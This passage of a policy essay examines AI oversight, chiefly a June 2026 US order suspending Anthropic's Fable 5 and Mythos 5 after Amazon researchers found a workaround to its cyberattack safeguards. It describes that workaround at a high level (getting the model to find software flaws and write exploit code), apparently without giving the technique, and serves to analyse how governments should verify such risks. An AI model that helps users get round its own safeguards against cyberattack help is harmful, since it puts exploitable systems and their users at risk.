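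The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. A company that signs its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agrees to set out in advance how much of each serious risk it will accept. It should go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The company doesn't need to observe a catastrophe before acting, but it makes the first judgement about its own model. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the code is binding law.

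In September 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, a narrower law than the one he had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe or give the state a general power to block a release. Its requirements are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense. In February 2025, before SB 53 and the completed Code of Practice, they judged that the EU fully met nine of their 15 goals for gathering evidence and that the United States met one.

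### The controls of June 2026

The US government took a much more drastic step on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work the same day. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The ban applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut both models down for everyone.

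The government has not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out. According to the article, the department most likely used an export law that lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Most of the public evidence about the danger therefore comes from Anthropic and unnamed officials, and they disagree.

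Both sides trace the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, L was large, because Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

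Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow workaround. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of joint investigation, reports that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Many weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

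This comparison is the most useful public evidence in the case because it addresses what the restriction could prevent. If attackers can get the same help from models that remain available, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost nothing, however capable it is. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't establish what the same technique could do against harder targets. A better test would try the technique on flaws that the weaker models can't exploit. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

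One outsider has given a public opinion of the Amazon findings. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that they were "not a jailbreak" but a request for help that defenders need. She has relevant expertise, though Anthropic chose to show her the paper. Her argument also does not settle the main question, because answers that help defenders find flaws can also help attackers.

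Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government had given no details when it asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. Whoever is right, this dispute is about trust, and how a company treats officials is weak evidence of what its model can do. A government might still reasonably act sooner if it doubts that a company will fix a fault.

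The order can be defended as a short precaution. Anthropic ran the model on servers, so the restriction was reversible, and if officials believed that Mythos's abilities were exposed, a few days offline could have done less harm than a few days of attacks. The case for the order weakened with each day that passed without a public explanation. It was also highly disruptive. Anthropic said it affected hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Ma quotes the policy researcher Ben Murphy, who warned that companies might respond by keeping more models in-house and telling the government less about vulnerabilities. That would leave officials with less evidence for their next decision.

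The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but nobody could test another model against that standard.

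Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it is evidence that the restriction was unnecessary. CAISI's own findings would settle whether the description is accurate.

The episode changed how other companies behaved. An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies can no longer treat such requests as voluntary. The centre often criticises the administration, but it accepts that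 the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. The public dispute is therefore more about what a government must show when it restricts a model than about whether it may restrict one.

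### What a decision to verify should state

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the June order required an NSA-led group to design a framework giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) describes as a stronger basis for reviewing models than the previous administration's order. But the government did not publish the framework when it finished it in August, so the public may not know what counts as passing the review, even if developers can learn how long it may last.

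Whoever decides to verify should state the question, the test, the deadline and the results that would lead them to lift or tighten the restriction. The last column of this table is an invented example of what the Commerce Department could have published on 12 June.

| Term | What the public learned in June 2026 | What the order could have stated |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Officials were worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Does this technique let a user exploit flaws that the same user could not exploit with other available models? |
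| Test | CAISI tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic | CAISI will try the technique on 60 recent flaws that the best other models failed to exploit |
| Deadline | None | Ten days |
| Result that lifts the restriction | None stated in advance | Fable 5 exploits none of the 60 |
| Result that keeps or tightens it | None stated in advance | With one to five, Fable 5 stays offline until new safeguards pass the same test. With more, Mythos 5 also needs a fresh security review. |

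Whether to restrict should depend on what the restriction would prevent. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale that could help assess this. It would score a workaround on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government should set the passing score.

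Before ordering the test, officials should check that it could change their decision. If Fable 5 exploited none of the 60 flaws, officials could be 95 percent confident that its success rate on similar flaws was below about 5 percent. If they would still keep the model offline, they should choose a harder test or admit that they have already decided to restrict it.

A deadline also needs a default outcome in case the test isn't finished by then. If the restriction lapses automatically, the developer gains by cooperating slowly, and if it continues automatically, the government gains by doing the same. One solution is to let the restriction lapse unless the developer caused the delay, and to require officials to publish new evidence if they want an extension. If release can't be reversed, as with a model's weights, the restriction should continue by default, but with a new deadline and a named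 person who has to justify keeping it.

Some of the evidence may have to stay secret, since a detailed account of a workaround would help people use it. The four terms can usually still be public. The Commerce Department could have named the number of flaws, the passing score and the date without describing the technique, and outsiders could then have checked whether the department kept to them.
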